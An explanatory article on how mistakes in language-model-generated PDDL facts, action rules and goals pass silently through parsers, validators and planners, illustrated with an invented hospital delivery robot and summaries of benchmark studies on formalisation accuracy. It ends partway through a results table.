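# How errors in language-model outputs spread into planners and automated decisions

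## What passes from a language model to a planner or decision system?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a chat window, a person reads the output and decides what, if anything, to do about it. Developers now also send the output directly to other software, which may be a planner or a decision system. A planner searches for a sequence of actions, such as a delivery robot's route or the order of steps in an assembly job, that leads from a described starting state to a goal. A decision system uses rules, scores, rankings or optimisation to turn inputs into a decision, without searching for a sequence of actions. One example is software that approves or refuses purchase requests.

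A planner computes with the statement it receives, so a mistake in a language model's output can become a wrong plan or decision with no person in between. By contrast, a porter who is told that a door is open and then finds it shut will go another way, and will probably trust the next tip a little less.

A developer can remove most random mistakes by running the model several times and acting on the most common answer. This doesn't help when the same sentence in the input misleads the model on every run, and the agreement between runs then makes the wrong answer look better supported than it is.

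### From text to action

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and unusually simple version of the pipeline. A person describes a task in English. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, translates the description into a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal language for planning problems. A parser reads the file according to PDDL's grammar and either loads or rejects it. The planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan. Finally, the language model translates the plan back into English, or a robot's control software carries it out.

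This split was based on the view that language models plan badly but translate well, and that PDDL is one more language to translate into. The case that they plan badly has weakened since 2023. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, compared six models that wrote plans directly with a small model that wrote PDDL and left the search to the planner Fast Downward. On Zenotravel, a benchmark about moving passengers by plane, the best direct planner solved 98.9% of problems and the planner-backed system solved 99.0%. The gap was still wide on package logistics, at 56.8% against 78.0%, though the small model had the advantage of training on problems of the same kind.

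Jiang and colleagues also added a repair loop. A checker looks for bad syntax, wrong types and misused vocabulary before the planner runs. If the checker finds an error or the planner fails, the error report goes back to the language model for a small repair, up to five times.

Decision systems, like planners, receive the language model's output. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop under the travel budget policy. The software retrieves policy passages, a language model drafts an answer, and a verifier assesses the draft. The system uses that assessment to decide whether to send the answer or hold it for a human reviewer. The retrieved passages cover spending thresholds for employees but contain little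 about contractors. If the system still sends the draft, the employee gets a weakly supported answer and the software records it. Xia and colleagues call the wider pattern cascading failure, in which software stores a weakly supported result, passes it to tools or uses it to justify later decisions.

### The hospital robot

In an invented example, a hospital robot has to carry a refrigerated medicine from the pharmacy to Ward B. One long corridor connects the two and is always open. There are also ten shorter routes, each of which passes through a door.

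Maintenance staff post a notice about each door. Every morning, a language model turns these notices into a list of open doors. The same model wrote the rule for carrying medicines when the hospital installed the system. Engineers supplied the rest of the planner's description, including the map. The planner looks for the shortest route that this description allows.

All ten doors are closed that day, so the right plan is to switch on the robot's cooler and take the long corridor.

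### What the planner receives

A planning problem has five parts, which Liu and colleagues write as a tuple ⟨S, s_init, S_G, A, f⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, s_init is the starting state, S_G is the set of goal states, and A is the set of actions. The function f takes a state and an action and gives the next state. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ in which each action is permissible in the state the previous ones produced, and the last action leads to a state in S_G.

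PDDL divides this material between two files. The domain file holds the action model: the rules stating what each action requires (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). For the robot, a correct carrying rule might look like this:

```
(:action carry
  :parameters (?m ?from ?to ?way)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (at ?m ?from)
                     (cooler-on)
                     (joins ?way ?from ?to) (open ?way))
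  :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (at ?m ?to)
               (not (robot-at ?from)) (not (at ?m ?from))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks that the planner fills in. The robot can carry medicine `?m` along `?way` only if it is in the same place as the medicine, the cooler is on, and the way is open and joins the start to the destination. Afterwards the robot and the medicine are at the destination and no longer at the start. A second action, `switch-on-cooler`, has no preconditions and one effect, `(cooler-on)`.

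The problem file holds the particulars of the day. Here is the core of it, without the lengths of the routes and with eight similar lines left out:

```
(:init (robot-at pharmacy) (at medicine pharmacy)
       (joins corridor pharmacy ward-b) (open corridor)
       (joins door-1 pharmacy ward-b)
       ...
       (joins door-10 pharmacy ward-b))
(:goal (at medicine ward-b))
```

Nothing in this file marks a door as closed, and nothing needs to. PDDL works by the closed-world assumption: the planner treats any fact that the file leaves out as false. `(open corridor)` is there, so the corridor is open. `(open door-1)` is missing, so door 1 is closed. `(cooler-on)` is missing too, which means that `carry` is not yet permissible, and the planner has to find its way to a plan of two steps:

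```
(switch-on-cooler)
(carry medicine pharmacy ward-b corridor)
```

The assumption that unstated facts are false saves a lot of writing, but it requires whoever fills in the file to know everything relevant. A textbook chapter, artint.info's *Propositions and Inference*, gives the example of a light switch. If the description omits the switch's position, the switch is taken to be down, even if nobody checked. Ordinary PDDL makes the same assumption, so a file that omits a fact doesn't show whether the fact is false or unknown. A discussion on Fast Downward's issue tracker (2013) contrasts PDDL with conformant planning, which looks for plans that work without full knowledge of the starting state and leaves unmentioned facts unspecified.

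In the LLM+P work, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the problem file for a puzzle about a tower of five blocks. The file looked right, but it used a made-up term, `empty`, and left out the fact that the bottom block, b1, stood on the table. Software can catch the made-up term by comparing the file with the domain's vocabulary. The omission breaks no rule of grammar, but the file then describes a world in which b1 rests neither on the table nor on another block. When the researchers put one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve.

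### Facts, rules, goals and whole plans

A language model may write any part of these files or write the plan directly. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed nearly 80 works on language models that build planning descriptions. They counted 30 papers in which the model writes the task (objects, starting facts and goal), 15 in which it writes the domain, and 15 in which it writes both. They attribute the larger number of task-writing papers to the many systems, in robotics for example, that already have well-defined domains.

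Facts about the current state go into the `:init` section. In the hospital, these facts record which doors are open, and the model writes a new set every day. A false fact can do damage until the next set replaces it.

The action model is reused across problems. The hospital's carrying rule, for example, goes into the domain file once, and every later delivery depends on it. Liu and colleagues assumed that a human expert had written the domain file and did not use the language model for it. Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs*, tested twenty models and concluded that some can write actions to complete a domain and help write problem files. Tantakoun and colleagues judge that domains are harder to construct than tasks.

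Goals are harder to write than they look, because a plan only has to satisfy the conditions in the `:goal` line. The original 1998 manual, *PDDL*, gives an example in which a briefcase at home contains a paycheck. The owner wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office, and wants the paycheck to stay at home, so the goal has three clauses, one for each object. If the paycheck clause is left out, a planner can return a shorter plan that satisfies the other two clauses but takes the paycheck to the office inside the briefcase.

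A language model can also pass on a finished plan, which skips the planner's search. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to solve the block puzzle directly. In its six-move answer, the second move put block b3 on b5 and the fourth put b2 on b5 too, although the puzzle allowed only one block on top of another. Mistakes like this are the easiest to catch automatically, as long as someone has written down the rules.

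### What the guarantee covers

A program called a validator catches these errors. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) presented one that later language-model pipelines have adopted. A validator starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking that each action's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. At the end, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal. It would stop at the fourth move of GPT-4's block plan.

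Planners offer a stronger assurance. Liu and colleagues point out that most classical planners are sound and complete, so any plan they return is logically correct and they will find a plan if one exists. Many can also find the shortest plan. But these guarantees are relative to the description the planner received, and so is a validator's result. Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating plans with exogenous events*, define the test as whether a plan is valid "with respect to the domain model". The same condition applies to the starting facts. Linköping University's lecture slides, *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019), call the information about the initial state "complete relative to the model".

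If one false line, `(open door-4)`, is added to the robot's file, the planner finds a shorter route and returns the same two steps with `door-4` in place of `corridor`. According to the description, this plan is correct and the shortest available. The validator checks the plan against the same false line, so the plan passes and the robot arrives at a closed door.

Some mistakes are caught before the system acts on them. Jiang and colleagues describe a logistics file in which the model named the package, the truck, the starting point and the destination correctly but left out a connection between two places. The parser accepted the file, but the planner found no plan because no truck could move. Somebody can see that failure and repair it. The line about door 4, however, is a silent error, a mistake that passes every automatic check in the pipeline, so the system acts on it.

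### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that suit this subject. A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

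For the hospital's delivery system as a whole, the fault is whatever made the model misread the notice about door 4. The error is the false line in the problem file. The failure occurs when the medicine does not reach Ward B on time. An error does not always lead to a failure. If the day's only delivery goes to another ward by another route, the false line does no harm.

Whether the false line counts as a failure or a fault depends on the component one considers. The language model fails when it outputs the line, because its service is to list open doors. For the planner, that failure is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe propagation as a chain in which one component's failure becomes a fault for the next. They also allow that a service can fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not describe the job adequately. The planner's part in the door-4 episode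 fits that description well.

### Failing separately and failing together

Two failures are independent when knowing that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. For example, if the battery in one alarm clock dies overnight, a second battery-powered clock of a different make is still just as likely to ring, so it is a real safeguard.

If two clocks are plugged into the same socket, a power cut stops both, and a third clock on that socket would stop too. This is a common-mode failure, in which several components fail together from a shared cause. With language models, the shared cause is usually a particular input. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the term similarly, as failure in the same manner owing to a single event or cause. Another definition from the IEC, the standards body behind that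 vocabulary, covers failures that look alike but may have different causes, and the IEC calls failures with a single cause "common cause failures". Both kinds make backups less useful. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has concluded from operating experience and risk assessments that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear plants.

Avižienis and colleagues caution that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, but unrelated faults sometimes do too. This applies to any comparison of language models, because two models that give the same wrong answer may have faults with a common cause or unrelated ones.

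The model's errors about the robot's ten doors can be isolated or shared. It may misread the notice for door 4 because of something peculiar to that notice, which makes its statements about the other nine no more suspect. But if all ten notices follow one template, with a phrase like "works complete, awaiting inspection" that the model takes to mean open, ten false lines enter the file at once. The carrying rule is even more vulnerable to a single error, because there is only one copy of it. If the model left `(cooler-on)` out of the preconditions, the rule doesn't require the planner to switch the cooler on for any delivery, by any route.

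## What mistakes do language models make in the facts, rules and goals they supply?

The false line about door 4 is an invented fact, and the carrying rule without `(cooler-on)` has a missing precondition. A language model can also leave out facts, add conditions or effects that don't belong, and write the wrong goal. The parser, a vocabulary check or the planner catches some of these mistakes, and the rest are silent errors.

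Each row below makes one change to the correct hospital files.

| Mistake | Change to the file | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | `:preconditions` for `:precondition` | Parser |
| Made-up vocabulary | `(unlocked door-4)`, where the domain only has `open` | Vocabulary check |
| Invented fact | `(open door-4)` added to `:init` | No check |
| Forgotten fact | `(open corridor)` left out of `:init` | Planner, which finds no route |
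| Missing precondition | `(cooler-on)` left out of `carry` | No check |
| Extra precondition | `(robot-at ?to)` added to `carry` | Planner, since the robot would have to arrive before it left |
| Missing effect | `(not (at ?m ?from))` left out of `carry` | No check |
| Extra effect | `(not (cooler-on))` added to `carry` | No check |
| Wrong goal | `(:goal (robot-at ward-b))` | No check |
| Unreachable goal | `(:goal (and (at medicine ward-b) (at medicine pharmacy)))` | Planner |

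The last column depends on the rest of the file. Leaving out `(open corridor)` stops the planner only because all ten doors are closed that day. If door 7 were open and the model forgot to list it, the planner would send the robot down the long corridor, and nobody would notice the omission. The wrong goal is harmless because the robot can move only by carrying the medicine. It would matter if engineers added an action for driving without it.

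### Files that look right

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models write problem files that look right but are wrong. Each model received an English description of a task and the correct domain file, and had to write the problem file. The tasks came from three standard domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. A parser could read 96.1% of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% matched the English description, so about seven in ten were well formed and solvable but described the wrong task.

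To get the last figure, the researchers needed a way to test whether two files describe the same task. They couldn't just compare the text, because one task has many correct files. Suppose there are three blocks and the goal is to have b1 on b2 and b2 on b3. Then b3 must be on the table, nothing can be on b1, and the robot's arm must be empty. One correct file may list only the first two facts, and another may list all five.

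The test assumes that both files use the same action rules, and compares their starting facts and goals. It turns each file into a graph, with one point for every object and one for every fact. Lines join each fact to the objects it mentions. Labels on the lines record the predicate, the object's place in it (since `(on b1 b2)` and `(on b2 b1)` are different facts) and whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal. It then adds to each goal every fact that must hold in all reachable states satisfying that goal, which makes the two-fact goal and the five-fact goal the same. Last, it looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

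Formally, two problems with the same action rules are equivalent if a one-to-one mapping f between their possible facts turns one problem into the other. In particular, the second problem's starting state must equal {f(p) : p ∈ s₁}, where s₁ is the first problem's starting state, and applying f to the facts in each of the first problem's goal states must produce the second problem's set of goal states.

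Some of GPT-4o's low score comes from adding types, which are labels such as "ball" or "room" attached to objects. The benchmark's block and ball domains do not use types, but other published versions of these domains do, and the models kept adding them. When Zuo and colleagues disregarded typing, accuracy rose by a large amount. They attribute the added types to training data. If they are right, the errors share a cause, and another run of the model would probably repeat them.

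A model's syntax score is also a poor guide to whether its files describe the right problem. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* tested twenty models on about 13,000 problems from the same benchmark. GPT-4o mini scored best on producing files that parse but among the worst on producing files equivalent to the reference. Llama 3.1 405B scored best on equivalence, at about 32%.

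### How far the gap has closed

Newer models have closed most of this gap on the same kinds of problem. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, built a pipeline that accepts a problem file only if it passes five checks. The file must parse, it must fit the domain's vocabulary and types, a planner must find a plan, that plan must pass the validator VAL, and a critic (a separate call to a language model) must find the file faithful to the description. If a check fails, the pipeline makes up to two attempts to repair the file, in a loop like the one Jiang and colleagues used.

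None of the five checks uses a correct answer, because a deployed system wouldn't have one. The researchers later compared the final files with reference files in two ways. A structural match requires the same objects, starting facts, goal facts and quantity to optimise, and ignores only differences in naming and order. The semantic equivalence comparison is the Planetarium test, which exists only for that benchmark's three domains.

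The table gives percentages of final files. In each cell, the first number is for a prompt without a worked example and the second for a prompt with one. Each run covered 56 to 60 problems.

| Problems | Model | Accepted | Equivalent | Structural match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0 / 58.3 | 26.7 / 41.7 | 20.0 / 41.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 100 / 98.3 | 93.2 / 98.3 | 81.4 / 91.4 |
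| | Opus 4.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 76.7 / 96.7 |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | GPT-4.1 mini | 77.2 / 75.0 | 84.2 / 71.4 | 84.2 / 71.4 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 100 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 98.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | GPT-4.1 mini | 41.7 / 48.3 | no test | 56.7 / 65.0 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 100 / 100 | no test | 66.7 / 98.3 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 93.2 / 100 | no test | 61.0 / 66.7 |
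| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0 / 73.3 | no test | 0 / 6.7 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 98.3 / 96.7 | no test | 6.7 / 13.3 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 93.3 / 100 | no test | 25.0 / 21.7 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, still shows the old pattern. On the Planetarium problems without an example, repair raised accepted files from 20 to 30 out of 60, but files equivalent to the reference rose only from 11 to 16. On the three AutoPlanBench domains without a semantic test, repair lowered structural matches from 40 to 34. The checks also rejected good files: 11 of the 60 in that run matched the reference but failed anyway. The critic is a weak point, since its verdict agreed with the researchers' in only 13 of the 24 cases they read by hand.

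The two larger models did much better. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote 60 equivalent files out of 60 on Planetarium problems, even without an example. GPT-5.5 wrote 55 out of 59. The pipeline had accepted all 59, so the other four are silent errors by this measure, because they passed every check but described a different task.

The 24.8% and 100% figures are not directly comparable, because Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a set of nearly 16,000 problems and allowed no repairs. A fairer comparison is between first attempts within the newer study, where the share of equivalent files was 18.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, 93.2% for GPT-5.5 and 96.7% for Opus 4.7. That is still a very large improvement, but the texts are easier than most real requests. Rosa and colleagues note that many of the descriptions are formal and close in structure to the file the model has to write, and for AutoPlanBench they generated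 the descriptions from the reference files with templates.

Results for PDDL 2.1, a version of the language with durations and numerical quantities, are much harder to read. Nearly all the larger models' files passed the five checks and few matched the reference. Some of the mismatches in this group are real mistakes. In one case, the text asked for a plan that kept a rover's recharges to a minimum, which needs a line like this:

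```
(:metric minimize (recharges))
```

GPT-4.1 mini left the line out. The file still had a solution, and the critic accepted it.

### Action rules

In both of these studies, people supplied the action rules. Models do worse when they write the rules themselves, at least in unfamiliar domains. For the 2026 benchmark *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 new domains by hand because they suspected that models had memorised the standard ones. Chatbots can now often reproduce a whole standard domain without being asked. The nine models tested, including o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, usually wrote rules that parsed and led to executable plans, but those plans were rarely valid under the correct rules.

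To test whether the model's rules are equivalent to the correct ones, a planner produces up to 100 plans for each of two problems under the model's rules, and a validator checks them against the correct rules. The test then repeats with the two sets of rules swapped. With the hospital's faulty carrying rule, the planner would return a plan that never switches the cooler on, and the validator would reject it under the correct rule. An extra precondition in the model's rules shows up after the swap, when a plan made under the correct rules fails under the model's.

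All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 improved so much on problem files that the newest models may well do better on rules too. The older models had trouble even in familiar domains. In the twenty-model evaluation, most models wrote acceptable actions, but far fewer of these actions were equivalent to the reference. The Llama models did badly because of a more trivial error, writing `:preconditions` instead of `:precondition`, which a parser always catches.

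### Mistakes that successful runs hide

In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, in which the model writes both files and learns about the world as it goes. One of their two settings was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as putting a hot slice of tomato on a countertop. Their system, PDDLego+, describes what the robot has observed so far, plans towards a subgoal, tries the plan in the simulator and updates the files. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 38 of 100 trials.

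Over those 100 trials, the planner stopped on 296 errors. It missed another 143, which were found only when the simulator rejected an action. Repair fixed 266 of the errors that stopped the planner and 106 of those it missed.

Gong and colleagues then went through 27 errors that repair had not fixed, from randomly chosen failed trials. Roughly a third were slips in syntax or types. Another third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as a rule for putting down an object that didn't require the robot to hold it:

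```
(holding ?o)   ; missing from the preconditions
```

The remaining errors were false or missing facts and bad goals in the problem file. The model wrote `(in winebottle cabinet1)` although no observation had mentioned a wine bottle and the prompt had told it to write only what it saw. It dropped rooms the robot had already visited because it overwrote the old file instead of adding to it. Some goals were empty or impossible, and one kind required the robot to find an object it was already holding.

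Many mistakes did no harm, so a sample of failed trials misses them. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from successful runs of CoinCollector, a simpler game about searching rooms for a coin. Only three of the ten were complete. Five omitted the `?from` location from the rule for opening doors, and two omitted a condition about closed doors from the rule for moving. The runs had succeeded because nothing in them depended on the missing parts. When the researchers reused the files in new trials, 20 of 30 trials succeeded with the complete files and 28 of 70 with the flawed ones. They had expected a wider difference, and the numbers are rough because there were only ten files.

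The fault in the hospital's carrying rule could go unnoticed in the same way. If someone had already switched the cooler on, the medicine would arrive cold and the rule would look correct.

### Goals that PDDL cannot express

Suppose a nurse asks for the medicine to reach Ward B within ten minutes. The hospital's domain has no clock, so the closest available goal is the usual one:

```
(:goal (at medicine ward-b))
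```

This is flawless PDDL, and the deadline is gone. The model should have answered that it could not express the request.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested how often models give that answer. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planners to test video games. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of the goals. The domain they used could express 45 of the goals but not the other 45, which included "destroy enemy's base within 30 minutes" and "jump ten times". They gave six models from 2025 the domain, a list of objects and one goal at a time.

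Each of the six models still translated between two and four of the 45 inexpressible goals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so least often and GPT-4.1 most often, and the total was 18 of 270 attempts, or about 7%. The prompt had invited the models to refuse and listed reasons for refusing. An earlier prompt without example reasons led to many more false translations, so a developer who only asks for a PDDL goal should expect a higher error rate. Only one answer in the experiment had invalid syntax, so a parser would have caught almost none of these errors. The results give each model's total but not which goals it got wrong, so the same few goals may have misled every model, or the errors may be unrelated.

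### When a different file is still right

A file can fail a structural match with the reference without being wrong, because the text may allow more than one reading. On the Planetarium problems without an example, 14 of Opus 4.7's 60 files failed the structural match, but all 14 were equivalent to the reference. Rosa and colleagues say that the structural score measures recovery of one particular file, not faithfulness to the text. The low PDDL 2.1 scores therefore can't count as error rates, and nobody knows how many of those files are wrong. Rosa and colleagues suggest checking whether plans for the model's file also work for the reference.

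The objection is much weaker against Planetarium's 24.8%. The equivalence test already accepts unstated goal facts, and it has a second mode for descriptions that don't specify which objects to use. If the text asks for a tower of three blocks without naming them, this mode compares the start and the goal separately, so any three blocks will do. The later results also suggest that ambiguity isn't the main explanation, because a model could hardly match the reference 60 times out of 60 if the texts were open to several readings. Exposure to the public benchmark and its conventions may explain some of that success, but the texts can't be very ambiguous.

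Other measures don't rely on a single reference file. The plan-based test in ALPSBench allows two sets of rules to differ as long as the plans made with each are valid under the other, but it misses differences that never arise in those plans. In PDDLego+, any description that leads to a completed task in the simulator passes, including the flawed domain files.

Balyo and colleagues had a PDDL expert read every translation of an expressible goal that differed from the reference, which is probably the fairest treatment of alternative readings in any of these studies. For the other 45 goals, they counted any translation as an error. One of those goals was to build an army of five tanks, in a game where "tank" could mean several things. A model got no credit for translating one sensible meaning. That seems the right way to score a system that acts without asking, since the planner might build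 five of something the person didn't mean.

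## How does one mistake become a failed plan?

A planner builds its plan from actions whose preconditions hold in its description of the problem. A mistake in the description can make an impossible action look available, or rule out an action that would have worked. It can also make the planner search for the wrong outcome.

The false line about door 4 makes a closed door look like a shortcut. Leaving out `(open corridor)` removes the one route that works that day.

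Mistakes in the rules have similar effects. If the carrying rule lacks `(cooler-on)`, the planner returns a single step:

```
(carry medicine pharmacy ward-b corridor)
```

The plan passes the validator, which uses the same faulty rule, and the medicine spoils on the way to Ward B.

An extra precondition makes the planner reject actions that would work. The model might add `(fully-charged)` to the rule, although the trip takes only a fraction of the battery. If the domain has an action for charging, the robot charges for an hour first. If it has no such action and the battery isn't full, the planner finds no plan.

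Once engineers add an action for driving without a load, the wrong goal `(robot-at ward-b)` makes the planner send the robot to the ward empty, because that takes one fewer step than bringing the medicine.

| Mistake | Example | What the planner returns | What happens in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | `(open door-4)` added | A route through door 4 | The robot stops at a closed door |
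| Missing fact, no other route | `(open corridor)` left out | No plan | No delivery until somebody steps in |
| Missing fact, another route | `(open door-7)` left out when door 7 is open | The long corridor | The medicine arrives later than it could |
| Missing precondition | `(cooler-on)` left out of `carry` | A plan that leaves the cooler off | The medicine arrives spoiled |
| Extra precondition | `(fully-charged)` added to `carry` | A charging stop, or no plan | A late delivery, or none |
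| Missing effect | `(not (at ?m ?from))` left out of `carry`, with Wards B and C both in the goal | One packet goes to B and then on to C | Ward B has no medicine |
| Extra effect | `(not (cooler-on))` added to `carry` | `switch-on-cooler` again before a second trip | A wasted step |
| Wrong goal | `(robot-at ward-b)`, with an action for driving empty | The robot drives to the ward empty | A correct plan for the wrong task |

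A plan may not execute as expected, or a planner may fail to find a plan when one exists. Which outcome is worse depends on what the plan is for. *GLIB* (2020), a paper on agents that learn action rules by trying things out, calls the first outcome ideal for such an agent, which learns from the unexpected result, and the second the real problem. A hospital planning a medicine delivery would prefer the second, because the medicine would stay in the pharmacy's refrigerator. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) similarly makes pessimistic assumptions about actions because its plans have to work the first time.

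A missing fact usually leaves the planner with fewer available actions, but it can add one if the action requires that fact to be false. For example, opening a window requires that it isn't already open. If window-1 is open but the file leaves out `(open window-1)`, the planner treats the window as closed and can include the impossible step of opening it.

### Mistakes that don't change the plan

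A plan depends only on the facts in its actions' preconditions and its goal. If the model makes an error about a door in another wing, the robot's route to Ward B doesn't change. For the same reason, the flawed domain files that Gong and colleagues found in successful runs didn't make those runs fail.

A false fact can ruin a plan even when the correct plan doesn't use it, so checking only the correct plan isn't enough. The correct plan for the medicine never mentions door 4, but the false line about door 4 ruins the delivery by making a shorter plan available. A mistake is harmless if the planner returns the same plan it would have with a correct file, or a different plan that works just as well. A false line about an eleventh door, on a route longer than the corridor, would be harmless while the corridor was open because the planner would choose the corridor. If the corridor closed for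 cleaning, the false line would no longer be harmless, because the planner could choose the route through the eleventh door.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) added noise to one quantity in an agent's model of its surroundings, the quantity that determined which of two goals was active. Of 240 runs, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time. A run's outcome depended on whether the noise flipped the agent's estimate at the few points where it had to choose between the goals. The model's total prediction error did not predict which runs would fail.

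### Why search selects optimistic mistakes

Suppose the language model reports each closed door as open with probability 5%, independently of the other doors. When all ten doors are closed, its list contains 0.5 errors on average, and the chance of at least one error is about 40%. If the planner uses a door whenever one is listed as open, its plan will therefore fail about 40% of the time, even though its route goes through one door at most.

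That would be right if the engineers had picked one door in advance and the planner looked up only that door. In fact the planner considers all ten and takes any shortcut that looks open. The robot reaches the ward only if the model gets every door right, so

P(failure) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Although the plan relies on only one door, it fails about 40% of the time. With twenty closed doors, it would fail 64% of the time. Adding shortcuts to the map makes the robot less reliable on such a day, because each shortcut adds another line that could be false.

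Leaving an open door off the list, the opposite mistake, has almost no effect. If all ten doors are open and the model omits each one independently with probability 5%, the robot has to use the corridor only if the model omits all ten, which has a probability of 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. An omission usually causes, at worst, a slightly longer shortcut.

The 40% risk applies to a day when every door is closed. If one door is open and on the list, the only dangerous false lines are those about doors on shorter routes. With five such doors, the risk is 23%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, so they would change if one misleading template affected all ten notices.

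On more ordinary days, the accuracy of the list the planner uses to choose its route depends heavily on how often the doors are open. Suppose each door is open one day in ten, and the model misreads open and closed doors equally often, 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 notices, 100 are about open doors, and the model lists 95 of these as open. The other 900 are about closed doors, and the model lists 45 of these as open too. So 45 of the 140 doors on the list, or about a third, are really closed, although the model read 95% of the notices correctly.

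The same thing happens with numbers. If ten routes each take 100 seconds, and a model independently estimates each at either 90 or 110 seconds with equal probability, the estimates are right on average. But the planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which will be 90 seconds unless all ten estimates are 110. In about 99.9% of cases, the plan therefore takes ten seconds longer than predicted.

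Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this "planner overfitting", where optimisation fits an agent's behaviour to the errors in its model. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) lists it among the known weaknesses of optimisers that search a learned model. The planner has no intent, although researchers often say that it "exploits" the errors. It ranks plans using the description it has, so a false line that offers a shortcut raises the rank of plans that use it.

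It is less clear that a more powerful search makes the problem worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners that used learned models of a control task. For every planner, the predicted reward was higher than the reward the agent received, by between 2.05 and 2.56 on average. Some of this gap comes from the researchers' training method, which tends to produce high estimates anyway. The researchers found no evidence that a planner combining gradient-based optimisation with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. The door calculation gives a possible reason, since even a crude search will find the false line if it checks all ten doors.

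The robot discovers a closed door when it gets there, but other mistakes can go unnoticed until later in a plan. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), language models planned moves in CoinCollector, the game Gong and colleagues also used. The game followed the direction of each move but ignored the room named in the plan, so the player could enter a room other than the one planned and continue. This happened in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds for one group of methods. In all but four of those rounds, the game rejected a later action in the same plan.

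After a rejection, the system can correct the file and plan again. The hospital's planner would remove door 4 and choose another route. That route would be the corridor, unless the list has a second false line. If ten doors are closed and each has an independent 5% chance of error, the list has two or more false lines on about 9% of days.

### Facts read from pictures

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, supply a planner with facts from images. It compared two arrangements. In the first, the model looked at a picture of the scene and chose the actions itself. In the second, the model only answered yes-no questions about the picture, such as whether the robot was holding a bowl, and the planner Fast Downward chose the actions.

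The question-answering system first queries the model about every fact that could be true in the scene. The planner uses the answers as its starting state and finds a plan. Before each action, the model checks the action's preconditions against the current picture, and after the action it checks the effects. If an answer doesn't match the action rule, the system repeats all its queries and makes a new plan. The researchers wrote the action rules, so the model could introduce errors into the plan only through its answers.

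Merler and colleagues compared planner-backed systems with direct planning on 75 tasks in Blocksworld, which involves moving stacked blocks between columns, and 75 in a simulated household. Averaged over five open models and four versions of each approach, the planner-backed systems solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks and direct planning solved 9%. In the household, the planner-backed systems solved 5% and direct planning solved 34%. GPT-5.2, a newer closed model, had the same pattern. With the basic prompts, it averaged 69% with a planner and 13% without one in Blocksworld, and 5% with a planner and 55% without one in the household.

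Merler and colleagues repeated the household test with blank pictures, using the model InternVL3.5 38B. Direct planning still solved 24% of the tasks, the same as with real pictures, while the planner-backed system solved none. The direct planner could rely on the written goal, the descriptions of the actions, some text about objects out of view and general knowledge of houses. Its household result therefore doesn't mean that the models saw the scene better when they planned directly.

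In Blocksworld, the accuracy of individual answers helps explain which models succeeded. The domain's only action moves a block to another column. The block must be `clear`, meaning that nothing is on top of it, and must not already be in the target column. The model also had to identify which columns were to the left or right of others, but the action never uses those facts.

For the 25 medium tasks, which have five blocks, the table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of fact and the percentage of tasks solved.

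| Model | `clear` | `inColumn` | `on` | `leftOf` | `rightOf` | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
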